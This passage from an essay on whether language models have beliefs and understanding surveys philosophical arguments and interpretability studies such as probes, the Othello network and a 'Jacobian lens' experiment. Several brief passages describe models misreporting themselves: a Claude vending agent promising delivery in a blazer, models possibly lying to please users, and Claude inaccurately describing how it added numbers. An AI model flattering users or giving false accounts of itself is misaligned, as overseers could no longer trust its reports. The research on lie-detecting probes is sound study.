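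Hilary Putnam defended this view in the 1960s by comparing humans with other animals. If pain were a certain state of a mammal's brain, an octopus couldn't be in pain, since its nervous system is very different. But an octopus probably can be in pain, so different kinds of nervous system must be able to produce it. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Vision is a less controversial example. As *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out, the light receptors of vertebrates and insects have opposite electrical responses to light, but both kinds of animal can see.

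Putnam's argument gives us a reason not to tie mental states to one material, but it doesn't show that all of them can occur equally well in other materials. Shevlin suggests that some everyday mental concepts are "deep", meaning that they apply only when a particular mechanism is involved. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, but they can still do tasks that most people do by rotating an object in their heads. We say that they manage without mental imagery, not that they have another kind of it. Nausea is probably a deep concept too. Belief seems "shallow", because we usually work out what people believe from what they say and do over time. Understanding how something works also seems fairly shallow, since one person might grasp how a lock works by picturing it and another by taking it apart.

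Functionalists still have to say what job a mental state must do, and their answer largely settles whether a machine can have that state. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that if this discomfort is part of what makes something a belief, a system without it may have no beliefs. But if a belief only has to guide simple assertions or choices, even a chess computer has some. So you can accept functionalism and still not know whether the helpline assistant believes anything.

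### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought that chess computers have beliefs. To predict a chess computer's next move, you can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then work out what a sensible player would do. If you leave your queen undefended, for example, you expect the computer to take it. You could never finish calculating what every electron in the machine will do, and studying its program would take far too long. Dennett called this method of prediction the intentional stance, and in *True Believers* (1981) he argued that all there is to having beliefs is being a system whose behaviour the method reliably predicts.

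He thought it was a mistake to look for some further fact that makes a belief real. In one of his examples, a programmer says of a rival chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This usefully and accurately describes how the program plays, but nobody wrote such a rule into the program, and no part of it stores that sentence. People, too, often believe things they have never put into words. You probably believe that no giraffe has ever won a chess tournament, though you had never thought about it until now.

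Dennett argued that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern, so he didn't regard beliefs as useful fictions. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would foresee the exact motions of his fingers as he placed an order, but without the idea of his wanting to buy shares, they would miss the pattern, because they wouldn't see that he could have placed the same order by speaking to someone.

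Jerry Fodor disagreed, because he thought that explaining people by their beliefs works so well only because beliefs are structured states inside them that cause what they do. On his view, something could behave as if it had beliefs and have none, and Block's lookup-table machine seems to be an example. Dennett could reply that nobody could build that machine, and that anything that can converse for an hour will have the right sort of organisation. That is probably true, but then the organisation seems to matter too, as well as how well we can predict behaviour by assuming beliefs.

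We can use the intentional stance to test the helpline's assistant. If it wants to keep the girl safe and knows what giving away a pet can mean, it should ask her about the hamster. If it doesn't ask, Dennett would have to say that it doesn't quite believe what it says about warning signs.

### From answering questions to having beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a bolder claim about current chatbots. Their argument goes roughly like this:

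1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a subject knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, though they deliberately leave consciousness aside. They also deny being functionalists. They treat answering questions as strong evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, you will suspect him of murder, even though an innocent man could conceivably be standing there. Likewise, they think the Chinese room shows at most that good answers could mislead us, which we already knew.

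Someone might object that the opening premise assumes what is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling whether something has a mind, with a success rate they would put at well over 99%. For example, we don't think refrigerators have opinions. An obvious counterexample is ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966 that seemed to take an interest in people's problems, but they think it fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a company vice president who didn't know he was talking to ELIZA wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

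This record is less impressive than it sounds, because until recently almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person. A cashier who has never come across a forged banknote may have a perfect record, but that is little evidence that she could spot one. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that we detect people and not minds, and answer that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But this shows only that we are willing to attribute minds to such creatures, not that we would be right if we met one.

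"Answers" may also mean different things in the two premises. A satnav answers the question of which way to turn, and few people infer that it has goals. If ChatGPT answers questions only in this sense, its answers don't show that it has beliefs, and if answering requires more, a sceptic will deny that ChatGPT does it. Cappelen and Dever imagine such a sceptic, Adam, who accepts that a chatbot has told him the capital of Spain but denies that it knows. They say he can't explain why it keeps getting such things right, or why he should ask it about geography again. But he can say that the model has stored a lot of accurate information and can retrieve it, which is also why he trusts an atlas.

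The comparison with an atlas is limited, though, because an atlas can't apologise for a mistake or plan a weekend in Madrid around a sore knee. Cappelen and Dever are right that the more of these things a system does, the odder it becomes to accept each description while refusing to say it believes anything. A sceptic has to explain which step in the argument fails and why.

### Representing the world and acting on it

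Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, try to do without any assumption about what our everyday descriptions show. They take existing theories of belief and desire, ask what the theories require, and check whether language models have it. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. To have beliefs and desires, a system needs internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act.
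2. Language models have internal representations of the world.
3. It is unclear whether they have stable dispositions to act.
4. Therefore, it is unclear whether they have beliefs and desires.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein look at five conditions from different theories. The state has to carry information about the world and affect what the system does. The system should reason with it in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Relations between the states should mirror relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Something like natural selection should explain why the system has such states, and Goldstein and Levinstein think training qualifies. They argue that models meet all five conditions. Among other experiments, they cite one in which researchers read the position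 on a game board from a network's internal states and then edited it. They admit that the conditions come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little.

Acting is harder to assess. A chatbot mostly produces text, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person who could only type would still have beliefs and desires. Programs that use a language model to write software also behave much as if they were acting on a plan. They break a job into parts, write code, run tests, and try another approach if a test fails.

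They give several reasons not to read too much into this, two of which don't seem decisive. One is that the user sets the goal, but an accountant wants to finish a client's tax return even though the client asked for it. Another is that each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones, but people with severe amnesia still have beliefs. A more serious problem is that a model's behaviour comes from its pretraining, its posttraining, the operator's instructions and the user's requests, with no clear order of priority. Its apparent goals may be a patchwork of separate tendencies. If a teenager begs the helpline assistant not to tell anyone, whether it wakes the worker may depend on which tendency happens to be stronger that night.

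### Two ways of explaining the mind away

Many people think they have good reasons to dismiss all this. Grzankowski and colleagues examine two kinds of argument for doing so, one based on the mistakes models make and the other on where their behaviour comes from.

According to the argument from mistakes, a model with a real ability should succeed wherever that ability is enough, so a failure should make us less confident that it has the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this, but warn that a failure can have other causes. For example, language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as the pieces "str", "aw" and "berry" instead of separate letters, in which case the mistake has more to do with how it receives the word than with how well it counts.

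In another example, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even to versions in which the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a well-known human mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although it was Noah's ark. In both cases, a familiar question triggers a familiar answer before the details are checked.

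The comparison shows that such a mistake doesn't prove a system can't reason. That may not reassure the people who run the helpline, because their assistant has to notice when one unusual detail changes the meaning of an ordinary-looking message.

The argument from origins is that we can explain what a model writes by its training or its arithmetic, so we don't need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Usually they don't compete. The helpline assistant, for example, can both predict tokens and wake the worker. The explanation without beliefs is also often less informative. "It multiplies matrices" is true whatever the model writes, so it doesn't help you predict what the model will write. If you suppose that the model can keep track of what each character knows, you can predict that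 it will cope with a new story, and then check whether it does.

They make an exception for reports of experience. The training data are full of people describing their feelings, so we would expect a model to produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on what a chatbot says about its feelings. Shevlin gives an example of a model describing itself in ways that have nothing to do with what it is or can do. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, a copy of its Claude model running a small vending business told customers that it would deliver their orders in "a blue blazer and a red tie".

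The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, with other human-sounding text. If the helpline assistant writes "I'm worried about you", it may only be writing what counsellors write. The words are better evidence if they fit the assistant's other behaviour, such as asking about the hamster and ringing the phone. The evidence is better still when the result couldn't have come from human text. If a program finds the fault in software that someone wrote yesterday, and the corrected version passes its tests, the program can't simply have copied the answer from an old discussion.

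Grzankowski and colleagues hold a view they call modest inflationism. They think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to a language model if we mean something fairly undemanding by these words. Fodor's account, for example, might leave out much of what human belief is like and still describe a simpler mental state that a model could have. They recommend much more caution about attributing consciousness and moral agency.

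### Playing a role

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that we think of a chatbot as playing a character, so that we can describe the character's beliefs and wishes without attributing them to the model. They illustrate the difference with twenty questions. A person playing this game thinks of an object at the start and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object, but it needn't have settled on one. If you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate that reply, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers.

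This helps to explain the blue blazer, since a shopkeeper in a story might well wear one. It also discourages us from treating a chatbot's remarks about itself as confessions. Shanahan and his co-authors recommend role play mainly as a way of talking about chatbots. Shevlin considers the stronger view that chatbots only play roles and have no mental states of their own. He places it between the view that they are mindless machines that should not be described in mental terms at all and his own suggestion that they may be "minimal cognitive agents" with beliefs and desires but perhaps not much else.

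His main objection to the stronger view is that a role normally needs an actor. When a character in a play seems angry, we can explain this by what the actor knows and wants to do. If there is nobody behind the chatbot's character, it is hard to see why predictions based on the character work so well. One answer is that the model combines pieces of human writing, as in the surrealist game "exquisite corpse", where each player adds to a story after seeing only a bit of what came before. Shevlin thinks this fits base models, which shift from one voice to another, but not current assistants, which keep up a consistent character while searching the web or working with other programs. Something stable in the model must explain this consistency, but it may not be much like an actor, who chooses the part and can stop playing it.

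Whether playing a part amounts to doing the real thing also depends on the task. An actor who plays a surgeon on television can't take out an appendix, but one who plays a translator and translates every sentence correctly is translating. A model has to spot warning signs to play a counsellor who spots them well, but it can play a caring counsellor without caring about the girl.

### Weaker kinds of belief

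If a yes-or-no answer seems forced, we could say that belief comes in degrees. Shevlin mentions people with Capgras delusion, who insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative. They are often very sure of this, but it doesn't fit with the rest of what they think about the world, and they may have no idea who arranged the replacement or why. Some philosophers place such delusions halfway between belief and imagination. A state can then be more or less like a typical belief in several respects, such as how it responds to evidence, how widely it affects reasoning, and how much feeling goes with it. A language model's states might score quite well on some of these and very low on feeling.

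The philosopher David Chalmers allows for something similar in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants researchers to describe AI systems by what they treat as true and what they treat as goals. So that researchers don't first have to show that these are beliefs and desires in the full human sense, he includes "generalised" attitudes, which work somewhat like ours but may lack some of their features. One of his aims is a running log of a system's attitudes. For the helpline, such a log might show that at 2:14 the assistant registered the girl as at risk, and that by 2:16 it had dropped the idea.

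A more relaxed view is that we can attribute beliefs to a machine whenever doing so helps us predict it, whether or not it really has them. A driver who says "the satnav thinks we're on the motorway" knows what it will do next and has made no mistake. This is a sensible policy, but it justifies the attribution only where the predictions work. The helpline may have predicted its assistant successfully on a thousand quiet nights by assuming that it wants to keep callers safe, but this doesn't show that the assumption will work on a bad night.

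### Answers that change with the wording

All of these views have trouble if a model's behaviour is too unstable. Slightly rewording a question can change what a model says, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. We say that a person believes something partly to explain why she behaves consistently in different situations. If the assistant rings the phone when the girl writes "I gave my hamster to my sister" but not when she writes "my sister's got my hamster now", it is hard to say what it believes about her.

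Human answers depend on wording too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two ways of fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the description of one option said that it would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it. When it said that 400 people would die under the same option, 22% did. We don't conclude from this that the participants had no beliefs, so the effect of wording on a model's answers isn't enough to show that the model has none. The relevant questions are how often wording changes the answers and whether the changes make sense.

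Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a chatbot that plays chess with you today needn't share the interests of the one that wrote you a poem yesterday. This is reasonable for chess and poetry, but much less convincing if the conversations differ only in the wording of one sentence, because you could then explain away any inconsistency by inventing another agent.

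Their other reply is that the varying answers may serve a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. What the model says might then differ from what it believes, and the instability would be evidence of lying. This might be true, but it could explain almost any set of answers unless someone can identify the goal independently. A researcher would have to predict which answers would please a given user and then check whether the model gives them.

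### Whether a model can understand causes

Tiehen argues that language models can't understand minds at all, because they can't understand causes. His argument relies on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causal reasoning:

1. Nothing can learn about causes from statistical associations alone.
2. Standard language models learn only from statistical associations.
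3. Therefore, they don't understand causes.
4. To understand what beliefs and desires are, you have to understand what they cause and what causes them.
5. Therefore, language models don't understand beliefs and desires.

His example comes from church records in Murcia, in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836. Economists found that a day was 71% more likely to be wet if it fell within a month after the local church had prayed for rain. But they don't think that the prayers caused the rain. Long dry spells in that region tended to end in rain, and they also made people pray. In Pearl's notation, the situation looks like this:

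P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

The first line means that rain is more likely when people have prayed. The "do" in the second means that someone makes the prayer happen, whatever the weather has been like, and this leaves the chance of rain unchanged. You can't tell from the records alone whether the second line is true, because they would look the same if God had been answering the prayers. You also need to know or assume something about causes.

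If the whole argument is right, the helpline assistant can write "someone is coming to talk to you" and the sentence will have its ordinary meaning, but the assistant can't assert it. Tiehen uses an account of assertion in which a speaker has to intend to make the listener believe something, and a system with no grasp of belief can't intend that.

The argument is weakest at its second premise. A table of rainy days and prayers contains no information about what causes what, but a language model's training text contains a lot. It includes the economists' own explanation of the prayers and millions of reports by people who changed something and saw what happened. The training text therefore meets the condition in the slogan Pearl likes, "No Causes in, No Causes out". Systems that write and test software also make changes themselves and receive the results.

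Tiehen could answer that a model learns only how the word "cause" relates to other words. He similarly says that models that do well on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs have learned statistical facts about words such as "belief" without learning about beliefs. But the argument would then depend on the claim that text can teach a system only about words, and no longer on Pearl's mathematics. People who think models can learn about the world from text deny that claim. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim about these models is controversial, and he allows that a machine with causal assumptions built in could escape the problem.

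### Understanding that isn't human

A machine might understand something without understanding it as we do. "Human-like" could mean that a system gets the same results as a person, that it gets them in the same way, or that it has the same experiences while doing so. Even in simple arithmetic, a system can be human-like in one of these senses but not the others. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned the kind of addition we use with clocks, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first it memorised the sums in its training data. Later it developed a general method that also worked for sums it hadn't seen, which roughly amounts to turning each number into a position on a circle and adding the turns together. This is a good method, though no child learns to add that way.

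It would be unfair to require a machine to have our particular strengths. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans can't have minds because we don't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. They also suggest that an AI system might have thoughts that no human could grasp, or states that are a little like beliefs but different enough to need another name. Shevlin imagines a civilisation on another planet whose members have no emotions or sensations like ours. He thinks that to make sense of what they did, we would still have to describe them as believing and wanting things.

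It is harder to say what would count as evidence of thoughts that we can't have. Suppose the helpline's assistant becomes very good at identifying teenagers in danger from a pattern in how their messages change over a week, but no counsellor can work out what the pattern is. The pattern might reflect something about despair that people have never noticed, or only that teenagers in danger tend to write from a certain kind of phone.

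Its success rate wouldn't distinguish between these, at least until the phones changed. The helpline would do better to ask what the assistant would expect if the details were different, for instance if the girl had given away a broken bike instead of her hamster, or if she were about to move to a flat that didn't allow pets. If the assistant adjusts its judgement correctly in many such cases, including new ones, it has grasped something about why the pattern matters, even if it does so in a strange way. If it can't, it is still a very good detector, but its ability is closer to a smoke alarm's sensitivity to smoke than to understanding.

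## What tests of AI systems show about understanding

Researchers often change one detail of a familiar problem to test whether a language model has followed it. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). In one of their problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. Adding irrelevant remarks like this lowered models' scores by up to 65%. The score of o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell by 17.5%.

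Millière and Buckner describe a sceptic who accepts that language models write sentences nobody has written before, but thinks they succeed only on problems close to those in their training data. The kiwi problem fits this account. In almost every textbook word problem, each number is needed for the answer, so a model that has learned to use all the numbers will do well until somebody adds an irrelevant one.

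Children learn the same habit. In 1979, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, and asked how old the captain was. Most of them (76) used the numbers to work out an age. They knew what sheep and captains are, but didn't use that knowledge in a maths lesson. So a system that fails in this way may still be able to follow the story, but its correct answers to the ordinary version may not have come from following it.

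These tests also become less useful after they are published, because newer models may have been trained on them. The kiwi problem has been on the internet since 2024, so a correct answer from a 2026 model proves very little. To test its assistant this way, the helpline would have to write its own pairs of messages and keep them private.

### Defining a concept and using it

An exam can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly, and all her haikus will be wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call a set of questions a "keystone" if no person could get them all right while misunderstanding the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the keystone right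 but still misunderstands the concept. If f is the model's verdict on each example x, f* is the correct verdict, and S is the keystone, then:

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The tests mainly used a correct definition as the sign that a model understood a concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write text in that scheme, it chose words that don't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't. It's hard to imagine a person giving this combination of answers.

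The study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model had to define the concepts, identify which examples fitted them, write new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The potemkin rate is the share of questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers double this share, so that guessing gives a rate of 1.

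The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Their potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both writing and editing them. The classification rate is doubled, so 0.55 means that they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, which is still poor. The rates for writing ranged from 0.23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.62 for Qwen2-VL.

Reciting a definition may be too low a bar, so Mancoridis and colleagues also required models to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. Models that met this stricter standard gave only modestly better answers later. A better objection is that people make such mistakes too. A psychology student can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a friend's long account of a failing relationship. The researchers argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models'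 mistakes, but they report no human scores on the same questions.

The researchers also devised an automatic test in which a model marks its own work. In one case, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a new question about a man whose father's grandfather was the brother of your mother's grandfather, and answered that you and he would be third cousins. This is correct because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents to both of you. But when the researchers gave this answer back to Claude in a separate query, Claude didn't accept it.

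The average rate on this test was 0.62, which is again a doubled figure, so the models' marks contradicted their own answers about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound, since a model may also fail to notice its own wrong answers. But a single slip in either answering or marking produces a disagreement, so a model that slipped about one time in five at each step would get roughly this score. Such a model would be unreliable, but comparing its understanding to a painted village front would be an exaggeration.

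Another test measured how often a model rejects its own examples of a concept. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst, with scores of 0.64 and 0.61, while o3-mini scored 0.03. On the self-marking test, though, Claude had the lowest rate of any model (0.36), and o3-mini had 0.66. The two tests therefore don't seem to measure the same defect. Only a repeat of the study with 2026 models could show whether models still define concepts so much better than they use them.

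### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

Results can become outdated quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all of these games. When it released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Readers could reasonably have concluded then that language models can't make sense of a new situation by exploring it.

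By late July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%. On 3 September, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text the model receives at each step).

*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the software around a model its "harness". GPT-6 Astra gained 37 percentage points from a different harness, so it is hard to know what either score shows about the model. If a chess player started losing because he couldn't see the board, we wouldn't say he understood chess less well. The standard harness may have handicapped Astra similarly. But a harness can also do part of the task itself, in which case the high score measures the whole system. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and it doesn't claim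 that Astra has general intelligence.

The low score in March was therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit. The high score in September doesn't show how the system succeeded, because developers had known the format of the games for months and could have trained models on similar ones. A new harness can change what the assistant does even if the model stays the same, so the helpline should repeat its tests whenever the software changes.

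### The Othello network

Researchers can also look inside a network. They often use a probe, a small separate program that tries to read some piece of information from the network's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it works. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network might never use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

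The best-known early example of both methods is Kenneth Li and colleagues' *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a small network to predict the next move in Othello, in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs by trapping them in a line. The network was given only lists of moves and never saw a board or the rules, but after training, almost all the moves it predicted were legal.

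Li and colleagues then trained a probe to read from the activations whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained network, so its low error rate depended on what the network had learned. They also changed the activations so that the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position.

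Many people took this result as evidence that a network trained only to predict sequences can build a model of the world behind them. Later research complicated that interpretation. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network's states were much easier to read in terms of "mine" and "yours" than "black" and "white". *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), by a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, reported that the network works out the board from many local rules. One rule is roughly that if someone has played on A4 and nobody had played on B4 before that, B4 is empty.

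Enough local rules that together get the board right amount to some kind of model of it, so contrasting the two can be misleading. But such a system may fail abruptly in cases that few of its rules cover. Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, and colleagues found an example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan, and it gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map they reconstructed from its answers had streets that don't exist. A taxi driver with a rough mental map would find a way round a closed street, but when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the share of journeys the network completed correctly fell to about 67%.

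### Probing for what a model believes

A probe for belief works in much the same way. Researchers collect a model's activations for true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and for false ones, and label them accordingly. The probe learns to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that people then reason that if the probe can sort new sentences correctly, the model seems to represent whether they are true.

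Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built a probe like this in 2023. But Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), found that probes trained only on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. A probe that does well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but badly on sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" has not learned to detect truth in general.

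Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They argue that models keep track of truth along two directions in the space of possible activations. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly:

τg + τpq

Here g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction whose meaning reverses when the sentence contains a "not". For affirmative sentences, the sum is τ(g + q), so a probe trained only on these will look along g + q. For negated sentences, it is τ(g − q), and the probe's reading is:

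τ(g − q) · (g + q) = τ(|g|² − |q|²)

If g and q have the same length, this is zero whether the sentence is true or false, so the probe can't tell the two apart. If q is longer, the probe labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences lets it find g. The early probes may therefore have failed because of how researchers trained them, rather than because the models lacked a general way of representing truth.

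Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also found that, in large enough models, changing activations along a truth direction can make a model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse. This is better evidence than a probe alone, but the direction might still represent something that usually goes with truth, such as Friedman and Duede's suggestion of "being widely believed by experts". To distinguish the two, researchers would need statements that experts are wrong about, which are hard to collect.

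### Swapping a spider for an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports the most detailed evidence so far that models use inner states as steps in reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied the company's Claude models. In one test, a model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It could answer "8" because that number often appears near words about webs in its training text, or it could first identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

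To look for such unspoken steps, they developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and every layer passes on a long list of numbers, h. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a tiny change in h would alter the numbers in the last layer, both for that token and for later ones. They then averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

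J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying a layer's numbers by J_ℓ and converting the result into vocabulary gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output at some point, though it may never do so. Averaging J_ℓ across contexts filters out effects that occur in only one.

In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider". When the researchers swapped the spider component for the ant component and left the rest alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 questions that also required an unspoken step. The swap produced the expected answer in 54% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

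The "spider" component might have partly represented "8", in which case swapping it would have changed the answer directly. To rule this out, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network, as you would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

Another experiment shows why a probe isn't enough. The researchers built ordinary probes for unspoken steps, such as identifying China when a question describes the country without naming it. Most of what these probes detected lay outside the states the lens picks out. Swapping the small part inside these states changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When the researchers kept the remainder from influencing the states picked out by the lens, its success rate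 fell to 6%. So most of the information about China that a probe could find contributed very little to the answers in this task.

The researchers also tested whether the model can use the same state for different purposes. In questions about France's capital, language and continent, they replaced the model's state for "France" with the one for "China", and the model gave the right answers for China. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. This supports the idea that the model has something like a concept of France that it can use in several kinds of reasoning. But many trials failed, and the researchers don't know how much of the failure comes from the model and how much from the lens.

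### Saying and doing

The researchers named the result after global workspace theory. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store that many parts of the brain can read. They argue that the states found by the lens play a similar role, because the model can report them and reason with them, while much of its other processing does not use them.

Researchers gave a model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal states. The model then said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The state that determined what the model said about the language had almost no influence on the language it wrote in. The test used only eight passages, but the pattern was nearly the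 same in all of them.

The researchers also removed the ten most active of these states at each point in a text. In the most extensive version of this test, the model's accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, while its scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging the mood of a text hardly changed. The model also did better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep track of the steps internally.

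This division could help explain potemkin understanding. If a model defines a rhyme scheme with one set of mechanisms and chooses its rhymes with another, it might do the first well and the second badly. As far as the studies show, nobody has tested this explanation, but earlier work at Anthropic found a similar gap. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

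People also have gaps between what they can say and what they can do. A native speaker of English knows that "a big red car" sounds right and "a red big car" doesn't, but she may be unable to state the rule. We still accept that she knows English. Such a gap is worrying mainly when we rely on what someone says to predict what they will do.

The lens has serious limitations. It can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it shows "prompt injection" as two words. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model connects them, and some of its lists make no sense. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, independently repeated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. He reports the results in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.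 In the same collection, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the workspace in the brain, welcome the findings but point out that a language model has no body, no lasting memory of events and little of the self-sustaining activity found in brains.

### Grading understanding by mechanism

If different mechanisms produce different kinds of success, it might be better to grade a model's understanding than to ask whether it has any. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, who wrote about the doctor and her diagnosis, propose grades based on what researchers find inside the model.

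A model has conceptual understanding if a single internal state connects the many ways something can appear. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a state in one model that became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and for photographs of it. A model has what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such concepts into facts and updates those facts as things change. The Othello network does this when it tracks the discs. The highest grade is principled understanding, in which a model replaces many memorised facts with a compact mechanism that generates them, as the network that learned clock arithmetic did.

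For the helpline, this means asking whether the assistant has one state for parting with something you love, be it a hamster or a guitar. It should also register that the hamster now lives with the sister. For the highest grade, it would need a general mechanism that connects giving things away with not expecting to need them, not just a list of known warning signs.

This scheme makes disagreements easier to settle, because someone can accept that the assistant meets the lower standards and ask for evidence that it meets the highest. But a model can have a good mechanism alongside worse ones, as Beckmann and Queloz accept, so a grade for the best one may be a poor guide to how the model behaves.

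### Why internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede object to relying too heavily on what researchers find inside models. Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that our "perfect internal access" to language models can make up for having less evidence about their behaviour than we have about people's. Friedman and Duede think this is backwards, because you often can't tell what an internal state is until you know how the system behaves in different situations.

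They give the example of belief and acceptance. A volunteer might treat every mention of pills as an emergency without believing that most of the writers are in danger. She accepts that they are, because a mistake would do so much harm. A probe for "this writer is in danger" might give the same reading for someone who believed it and someone who accepted it. Telling the two apart requires changing the situation. Beliefs should respond to evidence, such as the writer explaining that the pills are for hay fever, while acceptance can also change when the stakes change.

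Interventions are much more informative than probes, which are Friedman and Duede's main target, but they also depend on behaviour. Researchers have reason to call a certain state "spider" because replacing it changes the number of legs in the answer. If the answer had stayed the same or changed in an unrelated way, they would have needed another description.

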